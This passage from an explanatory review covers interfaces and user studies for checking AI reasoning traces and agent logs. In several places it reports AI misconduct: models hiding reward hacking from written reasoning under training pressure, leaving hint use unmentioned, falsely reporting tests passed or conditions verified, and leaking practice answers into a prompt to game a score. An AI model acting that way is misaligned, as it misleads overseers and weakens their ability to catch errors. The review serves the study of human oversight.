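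Eighteen people, most from computing or engineering, each examined three traces from the model DeepSeek-R1, with no time limit. They saw one as raw text, one as blocks and one as a timeline.

| Measure | Raw text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of summary of the model's strategy (median, out of 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating the share of steps spent on checking (median, percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
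| Workload (median, out of 100) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Ease (median, out of 7) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| People who correctly judged whether the answer was right | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

The drop in workload was statistically significant for the blocks, and the gain in ease was significant for the timeline. One participant compared the raw trace to "a book without chapters". Time did not differ significantly between the displays, perhaps because opening and closing boxes took as much time as the summaries saved. The near-perfect estimates of the share of checking are weak evidence of comprehension, because both displays showed that share directly.

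Seventeen of the 18 participants preferred one of the visual displays to raw text. The displays did not improve people's judgement of the answers, but there was little room for improvement because 17 of 18 were already correct with raw text. Felder and colleagues attribute the high scores to easy questions. To learn whether ReTrace helps with oversight, researchers would need harder problems and more wrong answers.

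### Following the reasoning without judging it

Describing a trace accurately is a different skill from finding what is wrong with it. A family might correctly summarise the aquarium trace as "it found the ticket prices, multiplied by four visits and subtracted the cost of the pass". That would earn full marks for understanding the strategy, even though the $30 was a guess. A good summary may even hide the guess, because "found the ticket prices" makes that step sound complete.

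A neat layout could also make weak reasoning look more orderly than it is. In the ReTrace experiment, people gave the same reasoning a median of 5 out of 5 for logical soundness when they saw it as blocks, and 4 when they saw it as raw text or a timeline. The difference is small and may be due to chance. Some participants instead became more doubtful when they saw how often the model had hesitated and rechecked its work.

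Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice flawed reasoning. They showed each of 800 online workers a picture, a short description of a situation, and a model's explanation of why the behaviour in it was morally acceptable or unacceptable. Some explanations were sound. In others, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction, or inserted a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

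| Explanation | People who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (out of 7) | Trust (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Missing steps were by far the hardest errors to detect. Sensitivity (*d′*), which accounts for false alarms on sound explanations, works out at about 0.75 for missing steps, 1.51 for contradictions and 1.44 for invented details. Park and colleagues note that some participants may have considered the missing step too obvious to need stating, so some unreported omissions may not have been oversights.

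A diagram may not solve this problem. If the bathroom solution skipped the conversion to feet, it would give an area of 60 × 120 = 7,200 "square feet". The graph would connect the two lengths in inches directly to the area and would still look complete. Zhou and colleagues planted nine kinds of error, including missing steps, and found no significant difference between formats for any single kind.

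People who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people who read sound reasoning (3.12 compared with 3.23), while those who reported an error rated their trust at 1.99. This doesn't prove that spotting the error lowered their trust, because participants answered the question about errors before rating their trust, and people who disliked a verdict may have been more inclined to find fault with its reasoning.

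Tone also affected how often people reported errors. When the researchers reworded explanations to sound hesitant ("perhaps", "might"), people reported errors in 50.4% of them, compared with 40.5% when the wording sounded certain ("clearly", "without doubt"). Agreement and trust did not differ significantly. These averages seem to include explanations without flaws, since people reported errors in about 58% of the flawed ones. Certain wording may therefore have reduced false reports of errors as well as correct ones.

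Software can help find missing steps if it is prompted to look for specific types of error. When Park and colleagues gave models a general instruction to find errors, the models caught 31% of the omissions. A prompt that listed the types of error raised this to 79%. Both prompts led the models to wrongly flag 20% of sound explanations. With a prompt aimed specifically at omissions, the models caught 90% but wrongly flagged half of the sound explanations.

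### When the reasoning leaves out the real cause

Even when the displayed steps are sound, they may not show what led the model to its answer, a problem researchers call unfaithful reasoning. This hardly matters for the bathroom problem, because if every step is valid, the area is 50 square feet however the model arrived at it. Zhou's software started from a finished solution, so its diagrams were never a record of how a model had worked out the answer.

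Leaving an influence out of the displayed reasoning matters more when the listed steps don't settle the answer. Suppose a family mentions how much the children would love an annual pass, and the assistant recommends one. The displayed reasoning might list prices, shorter queues and the gift-shop discount. If the remark about the children led to the recommendation, the family could check every listed reason and not find that out.

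Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports a test in which researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, the hint appeared in its reasoning only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). The model is now old, so the exact rate may not apply to current assistants.

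Training can make such omissions more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the model's written reasoning affected its reward. Google looked for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly, such as by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work.

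During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. Someone reading only the reasoning might have wrongly concluded that the model was behaving better. The share of shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of them, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

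In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's explanation that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in such mentions. Naru News reports that OpenAI saw something similar in 2025, when penalising a model's reasoning about cheating reduced the cheating without ending it, and the model stopped mentioning cheating in its reasoning.

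Displayed reasoning can still expose a great deal. Naru News describes other OpenAI research in which a monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60% of the cases where the model quit tests early to look as if it had passed. A monitor that could also read the reasoning caught 95%. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) calls written reasoning "a very useful tool that is worth preserving". A reader who sees the model admit to a guess or shortcut has good reason to reject or check the answer, but the absence of such an admission is only weak evidence that the model didn't guess or take a shortcut.

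A panel may also show the model's reasoning less directly than it appears to. Felder and colleagues chose DeepSeek-R1 partly because few reasoning models showed users their complete trace. But Gemini wrote the summaries of that trace in ReTrace's blocks, and they may leave out further details. Someone who reads only the summaries could miss a remark like "I'll assume the child's ticket is $30", even if the assistant wrote it in the trace.

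## Reviewing what an agent did

When an assistant works as an agent, its trace records actions as well as reasoning. The family could check which pages the agent opened and what it typed into the search box, instead of relying on the model's account of how it reached $140. But they would have much more to read, and most of it would be irrelevant to the answer.

### What a trace contains

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its trace has several layers:

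- The plan is a short list of steps in ordinary language, which the user can edit and has to accept before the work starts.
- Under each step, the agent describes every action it takes.
- When the agent completes a step, the interface folds these descriptions away and leaves a summary.
- A second pane holds the live browser and a series of screenshots. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot.
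- The final answer comes at the end.

*HANSEL* labelled each step in 96 web-agent traces. The average trace had 12.3 steps, of which only 3.1 helped to show how the agent had reached its answer. The others included loading home pages, scrolling, failed clicks and abandoned searches. Faulty traces may be even longer. When Mozannar and colleagues ran Magentic-UI on a set of web-browsing tasks, the median run took 237 seconds when the answer was wrong and 114 seconds when it was right.

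People often don't read the reasoning an agent displays. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped it or gave up on it because there was too much. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants who watched an agent live described switching between its text and the browser beside it, and they often missed actions because the page changed so fast.

Even trained readers disagree about what a trace shows. Kappa measures agreement between readers, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators marking the faulty steps in 50 failed traces reached a kappa of 0.54. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), two people judging whether an agent had verified its work reached only 0.29.

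### How the guessed ticket price got through

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues first watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use an unmodified version of Magentic-UI. Each person ran three tasks at once and could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again, so the results reflect the combined work of the person and the agent.

| Task | Wrong results among completed attempts | Example of an error |
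|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed three added items, but the cart contained two |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent did not scroll through the appetizer section |
| Work out the saving from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated the child's ticket price |

The last task is the aquarium example used throughout. None of the three people who noticed the estimated price got the right answer.

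An estimate is hard to spot once it is in the sum because it looks like any other number. Several participants reviewed mainly the final result, or looked further only if something in it seemed unlikely. With the invented prices from earlier, the result is a plausible saving of $140. To find the estimate, the family would have to open the right step and read that a search failed.

The agent made another assumption that even fewer people noticed. It treated the family as living outside Washington state, although residents could claim a different price. Two of the 12 participants realised this, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The formula for the saving shows how much such an assumption can matter:

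saving = 4 × (2 × adult price + child's price) − pass price

If residents pay $5 less for each of the eight adult tickets, the saving falls by $40, the same amount as when the child's price was wrong.

The agent's assumption about residency seems to have depended on the website's layout. On the aquarium's site, where visitors had to tick a box to claim residency, the agent consistently assumed they were not residents. On the site of a children's museum in the same city, which listed all its prices on one page, it consistently assumed they were.

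The aquarium also charged different prices on different days. The three people who noticed this wanted different calculations, such as an average, the highest price or weekends only. If an adult ticket costs $36 on quiet days and $44 on busy ones, the family saves $108 or $172 depending on when it goes. Nobody can check which figure is correct until the family says which days it means. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else, so the ten wrong results are not simply disagreements of this kind.

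Participants who noticed a problem did not always check it. One saw that the agent was not using the official website, said that this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway.

Mozannar and colleagues, who appear to report on the same sessions, found that the interface scored 74.6 out of 100 for usability and that three quarters of participants agreed it was easy to use. People can like working with a trace even when they miss most of what went wrong.

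### A flowchart, citations or a checklist

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three shorter ways to present a finished trace. Each linked to screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted, and the full trace remained available:

- The flowchart drew the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation design was a short written account of the answer and how the agent reached it. Clicking an underlined phrase opened the supporting screenshot.
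- The specification had two lists. Requirements were conditions that the answer had to meet, such as a train ticket being for a Friday, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. Assumptions were choices the agent had made that affected the answer, such as pricing a museum membership without guests.

Twelve employees, eight of them from the earlier study, judged whether the results were right. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

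| Design | Wrong results caught | Right results accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 seconds |

On these figures, the specification helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, because they caught more errors without rejecting more right answers. But it led the flowchart by only six judgements. The 26-point gap is less than twice its standard error of about 14 points, and that calculation doesn't account for each person judging two wrong results per design.

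A bigger problem is that each design had its own three tasks, two with wrong results and one with a right one, so the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to spot. People also spent over two minutes longer on each task with the specification and consulted the original trace more often (eight times, versus four with the flowchart and two with the citations). The study was a way to choose a design for further testing, and its ranking should be used only for that purpose.

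People's comments about their mistakes are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong result often said the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable", and another that the steps seemed logical. But an agent can follow a sensible process and still get the answer wrong, as with the guessed ticket price.

A view of an agent's process can show that it skipped a step. One participant caught an error because the agent had never read a review to see whether its author had a child. The view helps much less when the agent took the step but did it badly. The diagrams of school mathematics, by contrast, let a reader check each calculation directly.

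Removing the process did not work well either. People using the specification complained that they could no longer follow what was happening, and one called the context "very torn apart". Participants ranked the specification first on average by preference and the full Magentic-UI trace last, but the full trace came first when eight of them ranked the same designs by how well they supported checking. People seem to want the detail available without having to read it all.

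### Why an agent's own summary looks reasonable

The agent usually writes the summary that people read first. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with the logs of real coding sessions. The typical session had 59 actions and a closing report with four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. Some shortening is unavoidable, since a report that covered every action would be as long as the log.

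To measure this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of actions. They calculated how much of the report's sequence also appeared, in the same order, in the plan, and subtracted the share that appeared in the log:

drift = share of the report found in the plan − share of the report found in the log

Suppose the family's agent planned to find the adult price, find the child's price, find the pass price and calculate the saving. It did everything except find the child's price, but reported all four steps. The whole report matches the plan and three quarters of it matches the log, so drift is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. (The study itself used broader categories, such as reading a file or running a command.)

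Across 2,327 sessions, median drift was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But drift rose as agents departed further from their plans (correlation 0.55). A summary is thus most likely to resemble the original plan when the agent did something else, which is when a reader most needs to know what it did. The measure is coarse, because drift can take only a few values for a report with four claims, and it does not show that the reported outcomes were false.

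Some were unsupported, though. One report stated that all tests had passed when the agent had only searched the test files and never run them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claim about an outcome if no action in the log verified it. In the aquarium example, the mark would appear beside the child's price.

### The combined interface

In their final experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues attached the specification to the full trace. Selecting a requirement or assumption scrolled the trace to the relevant text and screenshot and highlighted both. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. They compared this interface with a copy of the existing Magentic-UI trace.

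Twelve new participants each judged eight results, four with each interface. Half of the results were wrong. Participants had about five minutes for each result and could use the web freely.

The table reports each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. For the time people took when they caught an error, *g* is (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 × 0.97 ≈ −0.65. The 95% interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

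| Measure | Existing trace | Combined interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time on all tasks | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence on all tasks (out of 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
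| Confidence when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

People made 48 judgements with each interface, and 37 were correct with the combined interface against 35 with the existing trace. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong results (54%) with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from the right results, of which people accepted all 24 with the combined interface and 22 with the existing trace.

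The time saving is uncertain because its interval includes zero. It also applies only to errors that people caught, and the two sets of caught errors may have differed in difficulty.

The rise in confidence has the strongest statistical support, although that support is weak. The interval only just excludes zero, there were 11 missed errors with each interface, and the calculation treats them as if they came from different people. Comparing right and wrong answers within each interface makes the result more troubling. With the existing trace, people who accepted a result were much more confident when it was right (5.05) than when it was wrong (3.64). With the combined interface, their confidence was 4.71 when it was right and 4.82 when it was wrong. If that pattern is real, people using the combined interface could no longer use their doubts to decide which accepted answers to check again.

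*HANSEL* found a similar combination of results with a different design, which showed people live copies of the web pages behind an agent's answer. Its 14 participants reached correct answers in 130 seconds on average, versus 168 with the baseline, and their confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. Some of the added confidence may have been justified, since accuracy also rose slightly, though not significantly. But some participants accepted an answer after checking only that the agent had taken the expected actions.

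Many participants in the experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redid the task themselves on the web. This may have narrowed the gap between the interfaces, and it means that 54% may overestimate what people catch from a trace in daily life. Several participants wanted a lighter check because they would not normally put in that much effort, and repeating the whole task removes most of the benefit of delegating it.

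### Ticks that repeat the agent's mistake

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the requirements, assumptions and highlights by hand and based them on the agent's account. If the agent wrongly reported in the trace that it had met a requirement, the requirement still got a green tick. Under that rule, the restaurant order from the first study would have had a tick beside "three items in the cart", although the cart contained two.

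The rule was realistic, because software that reads only the agent's text would often make the same mistake. But a reader could easily think the tick meant that someone had checked the requirement, when it meant only that the agent had reported meeting it. One participant said that the tick made the system seem "100% confident". Another accepted the result because they found the plan, the requirements and the assumptions sensible.

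Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may have contributed to the higher confidence. They did not test a version without ticks, so the highlights, the links or the tidy layout could equally be responsible.

People can be highly confident in an agent's defective code when it passes the supplied checks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but contained a defect. Although the instructions said that the checks covered only basic functionality, participants handed over the defective code in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

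In 65 of the 71 cases, people checked beyond the pass mark, but they often checked the wrong thing. One task was to total a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not. In 35 cases, people produced evidence that could expose the defect, but in five of those they did not recognise what it meant.

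Participants in the experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had the same habit. They often checked the arithmetic, or whether a screenshot matched the text, but missed an error elsewhere. Dissanayake and colleagues did not test the same defects without a passing check, so their study does not prove that the pass mark caused the confidence.

Using another model to award the ticks would help only if that model checked the right evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs and identified 44 in which a verifying agent had wrongly approved something. The faults it missed included invented facts, misread pages and corrupted messages between agents. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge whether the log supported an agent's claims. Of 99 sampled claims that simple matching could not settle, the model judged 66 to be supported, while a person judged 36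 to be.

A panel could avoid some confusion by using different marks for "the agent reported this" and "a separate check confirmed this". The second mark should open the evidence behind it. The distinction matters even when the answer is right. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a research agent found the correct essay title but wrongly reported that it had independently verified every condition.

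### Showing what the agent did not do

A list of an agent's actions, however well organised, does not show the sources the agent never opened. Participants in all three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues encountered this problem. One said that citations forced people to check the answer by following the agent's own path. Another said that the final interface let them check particular facts but not whether the search had been complete.

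The specification partly solved this problem. Its assumptions point to alternatives the agent did not choose, and the yellow question mark distinguishes "found nothing" from "found evidence against". One participant in the second study ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent could not find, while the other two designs conveyed confidence for which "there really wasn't any" basis.

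Shortening a trace can work against this aim. *HANSEL* instructs its model to discard abandoned plans and blocked pages because they do not support the answer. That makes the evidence quicker to review, but it might also remove a failed search for the child's price. The design can still reveal when an answer has no evidence at all. One agent named the bar closest to a Philadelphia museum from its own knowledge, without visiting a page, so *HANSEL* would have had no evidence page to show.

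For tasks that involve choosing among many options, a panel could borrow from how researchers review shopping agents. *CAVEAT* (2026) recorded how many products an agent had inspected, why it stopped, and whether it had ever looked at the best one. A user won't know which product is best, but seeing "inspected 4 of 60 results" would warn them that the product the agent calls the cheapest may not be.

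In the aquarium example, the panel could also show how much each gap matters. The entries below use the invented prices.

| Entry | What the family would see | Effect on the $140 saving |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The pass costs $300, according to the aquarium's price page | None |
| Searched for, not found | The price of a child's ticket | See the next entry |
| Assumed | A child's ticket costs $30 | Falls by $4 for every $1 that the real price is lower |
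| Assumed | The family lives outside Washington state | Falls by $40 if residents pay $5 less per adult ticket |
| Not tried | The booking page, which may list the child's price | Unknown |

The family could then see that the pass saves $20 even if the child gets in free (4 × $80 − $300), as long as the other prices are right, and could check their residency instead. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues likewise suggest testing several paths and reporting a range of outcomes.

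Much of the material for such a panel is already in the trace, but it is difficult to get software to pick it out. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 72% of failed runs contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight models could identify decisions that a user should verify. They gave each model the record of real coding sessions up to the point where the user objected to something. In one example, an agent's clean-up routine risked deleting data that the user wanted to keep. They also built software that groups related actions and links them to their evidence before the model reads them. This improved most models' scores, but the best score for identifying the decision was still only about 0.52 out of 1.

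A list with gaps of that size could itself mislead people. In the final experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, two participants suspected that the interface had missed some assumptions when it listed few or none. A less wary reader might conclude from a short list that the agent had assumed very little.

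## From finding an error to correcting it

Three people noticed that the aquarium agent had guessed the child's ticket price, but none of them got the saving right. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues did better. They recognised evidence of a hidden defect in about 30 of 71 cases and handed over code without the defect in 28, so most who saw the problem apparently got it fixed. They could ask the agent for a repair and rerun the case that had failed. For the aquarium users, the price was hard to find and the calculation rested on other doubtful assumptions. To correct an error, a user has to know what to change, have a control that changes it, and see whether the change worked.

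### Knowing what to change and whether it worked

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how far a model's corrections depend on what the user tells it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash inserted errors into answers to difficult questions, many about code or mathematics. In one example, it removed the condition that limited a database command to inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote simulated user complaints with varying amounts of detail. It and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then revised the answers.

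| What the model received | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| A complaint that the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| A description of the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| The fix | 95.6% | 80.8% |

With the smaller model, a user who could only say that something was wrong got far fewer errors fixed than one who knew the answer. The larger model needed little help, but these were errors it could often fix from its own knowledge. If an agent never found the child's ticket price, telling it that the total is wrong might only produce another guess.

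Complaints from real conversations also helped, raising the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. These figures are less reliable because a model judged whether each revision dealt with the complaint, and on real conversations it agreed with human labels only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors).

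Checking a revision can be as hard as checking the original. The people who labelled the revisions could not rule out that fixing one error had introduced another. Asking a second model which version is better may not help. Don-Yehiya and colleagues picked out cases where Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the problem only after receiving feedback. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the corrected version in 54.6% of the cases with planted errors and 34% of those with real complaints.

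A panel that lists the current settings can make a change easier to check. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026), people edited maps by instructing a model or by using ordinary controls. They often could not tell from the map alone how much the model had changed. One person asked the model to group election results in steps of 0.25. The map changed, but the settings panel showed that the edit was partly wrong because the model had only switched to equal intervals.

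### What a user can change

Suppose the family learns that the child's ticket costs $20 instead of $30, so the pass saves $100 instead of $140. The available controls would have different effects.

| Control | What the family does | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the text | Replaces $30 with $20 in the answer | The $140, unless they change that too |
| Change the sources | Adds the page that lists the child's price | The assistant may misread the page |
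| Change an assumption | Sets the child's price to $20 and has the software recalculate | Other assumptions, such as the adult price |
| Redirect the agent | Sends it back to the step before the guess, with instructions to check the booking page | The agent may make a new mistake |
| Alter the assistant's picture of the user | Tells it that they live in Washington state | The guessed ticket price |

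Editing the text gives the most direct control, but the user has to find every sentence the error affects. PaperTrail's users edited no more than people with a simpler panel, even though they trusted the model less. The other controls change an input and leave the assistant to redo the work. VizCopilot's users did this by dragging a subtopic into the chat, and some participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to edit the agent's assumptions. Changing an input can correct every figure that depends on it, but a wrong change will introduce errors into those same figures.

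### VibeTrace

Redirecting an agent usually means interrupting it or starting again. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who found both options too coarse. An error could spread if they let the agent continue, but restarting it meant losing sound work. The researchers built VibeTrace, which draws the agent's work as a diagram and lets the user resume from any earlier action.

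The software sorts the agent's actions into 12 types, such as reading a file, writing code and asking the user a question. It divides each request into cards, one for each subtask or helper agent. On a card, icons joined by arrows lead from the request to the outcome. Larger icons mark actions that took longer, and an icon's opacity shows how much text the model processed. Failed actions are red. Clicking an icon opens the matching part of the conversation.

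To redirect the agent, the user selects an earlier action and types a new instruction. The agent keeps everything it did before that point, and the new branch appears beside the old one. One user building a meal-suggestion app found that the agent had chosen the colours and style without asking. The user went back to the point just before coding began, which preserved the agreed list of features, and told the agent to settle the design first. The agent asked several questions and produced a version closer to what the user wanted.

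Users can also comment on a step. VibeTrace turns useful comments and corrections into "skills", written instructions that the agent can apply to later tasks. A comment may therefore prevent a later error without correcting the current one.

Yan and colleagues tested the diagrams on 20 people who had used coding agents. Each person answered ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real coding sessions. Five excerpts appeared as VibeTrace diagrams and five as the text log of OpenCode, the agent on which VibeTrace runs. People answered 95% of the questions correctly with the diagrams and 76% with the log, and took an average of 44.0 seconds with the diagrams, compared with 99.7 seconds with the log. Both differences were statistically significant.

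Some questions asked where an error was, while others asked what the agent had done or why it had failed, so the 95% figure is not an error detection rate. The questions also told people what to look for. The red icons are most useful when a command fails outright. If an agent writes down a guessed ticket price, it has completed its action, so its icon would probably look normal. Participants in this study did not correct anything.

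Yan and colleagues tested steering without human participants, using a benchmark of real software bugs in which automatic tests check whether a repair works. The agent first attempted 30 repairs. When one failed, software sent the agent back with a fixed hint to look harder for the root cause and make a minimal change. VibeTrace turned this experience into skills, and the agent then attempted 20 new repairs, five times each.

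The agent succeeded in 68% of attempts with these skills, compared with 65% with no skills and 65% with skills learned from traces without feedback. The feedback-based skills also cut costs by 15.5% and time by 14.5% compared with no skills. But judging by the variation between runs, the three-point gain in success has a standard error of about 2 points, and testing only 20 different bugs adds further uncertainty. The experiment also measured whether feedback on old tasks helped with new ones, not how often redirecting a failed run made it succeed. And automatic tests identified the failed runs for the software, whereas a human overseer would have to work out which runs had failed.

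Eight experienced users also tried the full system, including the controls for redirecting the agent. They rated its usability at 85.9 out of 100, but the researchers did not measure whether the users' finished work contained fewer errors.

### AgentGUI

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) likewise tested people's understanding of traces separately from steering. The interface shows several agents as workers at desks in a cartoon office. Opening a desk shows the agent's activity, a timeline, files and commands.

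Eight people each answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two long runs. They viewed one run in AgentGUI and the other in the Hermes Dashboard, the agent's existing display. They averaged 90 seconds per question and 93% accuracy with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. One unusually low score of 50% pulled down the dashboard's average accuracy. If that score came from a single participant, the other seven averaged about 84%.

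The time savings were clearest for questions about how long the agent had spent on each activity (59 seconds faster) and which files it had produced (74 seconds faster). AgentGUI shows a timeline, whereas dashboard users had to work out durations from message timestamps. Because the quiz told people where to look, the experiment mainly measured how quickly they can look things up.

One run did contain a serious fault. The agent was supposed to write a general prompt for answering medical questions, but it broke the rules by putting the answers to the practice questions into the prompt. It scored 100% on those questions and 42% on the real test. The published accuracy figures do not show how many participants noticed the fault.

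AgentGUI lets users interrupt an agent with a message, rewrite its task or hand the work to a stronger model. Zhao and colleagues did not test these controls with people and name live human steering as future work. They tested an automated manager instead, a model that breaks the task into requirements, checks the agent's files and sends the agent feedback on what is missing. In the test, agents had to produce 15 items from an invented patient record of 98 files.

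After one audit, task completion rose from 10% to 26% with the smallest of four models, from 44% to 78% with the second largest, and from 92% to 98% with the largest. The scoring software checked only whether the items existed, so a file with the wrong diagnosis would count as complete. The experiment did not include agents that were only reminded to check their work, so it is unclear how much the audit itself contributed.

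### The assistant's picture of the user

Some errors come from the assistant's inferences about the user. In 2024, Yida Chen, Fernanda Viégas, Martin Wattenberg and colleagues built TalkTuner, a dashboard that showed a chatbot's internal estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and let the user change them. It ran on a version of Meta's Llama 2, now an old model.

The estimates come from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a conversation. Researchers collect activations from conversations where they know the user's traits, then train a small classifier, called a linear probe, to predict a trait from them. In its simplest form, the probe calculates:

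estimated probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *a* + *b*)))

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights that the probe has learned, and *b* is a constant. To change the estimate, the software adds a multiple of the same weights to the activations while the model writes its reply:

new *a* = *a* + *s* × *w*

The setting *s* controls the strength of the change. Suppose a probe estimates whether the user has a university degree from only two activations, *a* = (2, 1), with *w* = (0.5, −1) and *b* = 0. Then *w* · *a* is 0, and the probe gives a 50% chance that the user has a degree. With *s* = 2, the activations become (3, −1), *w* · *a* becomes 2.5, and the estimate rises to 92%. The model then continues from the altered activations, so its later answers may change even though the user's messages are the same.

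One advantage of this control over the others is that users already know their own age and education. But a correct profile does not guarantee a correct answer. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* that a model may hold demographic information without using it in a decision, and that changing activations can unintentionally affect unrelated behaviour. A user would need to compare answers before and after the change to see what it did.

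TalkTuner improved people's own ratings of transparency and of their experience, according to Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*. Those ratings do not show whether the chatbot's answers became more accurate. Some of TalkTuner's creators later found similar internal pictures of the user in several other open models, as Chen, Wu and colleagues report in *What Kind of User Are You?*

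Few later tools give ordinary users the same control. Huang and colleagues list 11 interfaces to models' internal workings. Three are for lay users, and of those only TalkTuner lets users change anything. Their own proposed tool, Latent Mirror, is still untested but would also show which messages led to an inference. For example, someone who keeps receiving low-salt recipes might discover that the assistant had inferred an illness from a symptom they mentioned once.

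The other two tools for lay users show the model's traits instead of the user's. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that gives emotional support. About half saw a chart predicting how honest, empathetic or flattering their chatbot would be. They trusted their chatbots more than the others did (5.60 versus 5.13 out of 7). But both groups wrote about the same number of versions of the instructions (1.64 versus 1.58), and their finished chatbots had similar predicted traits.

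One participant had asked for honesty, saw in the chart that the chatbot was not prioritising it, and then received false information. Another found it "hard to do small tweaks" because rewording the instructions changed the whole character. Participants could see a problem in the chart but had no separate control for each trait.

The 2026 experiment by Karny and colleagues had 246 participants. Those who saw a chart rated the chatbot's traits more accurately, and a chart that updated during the conversation worked better than a fixed one. But the researchers judged accuracy against the same internal scores that the chart displayed, so participants could have done well by remembering the chart. The interface gave participants no way to change the traits.

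### Which studies measured a corrected result

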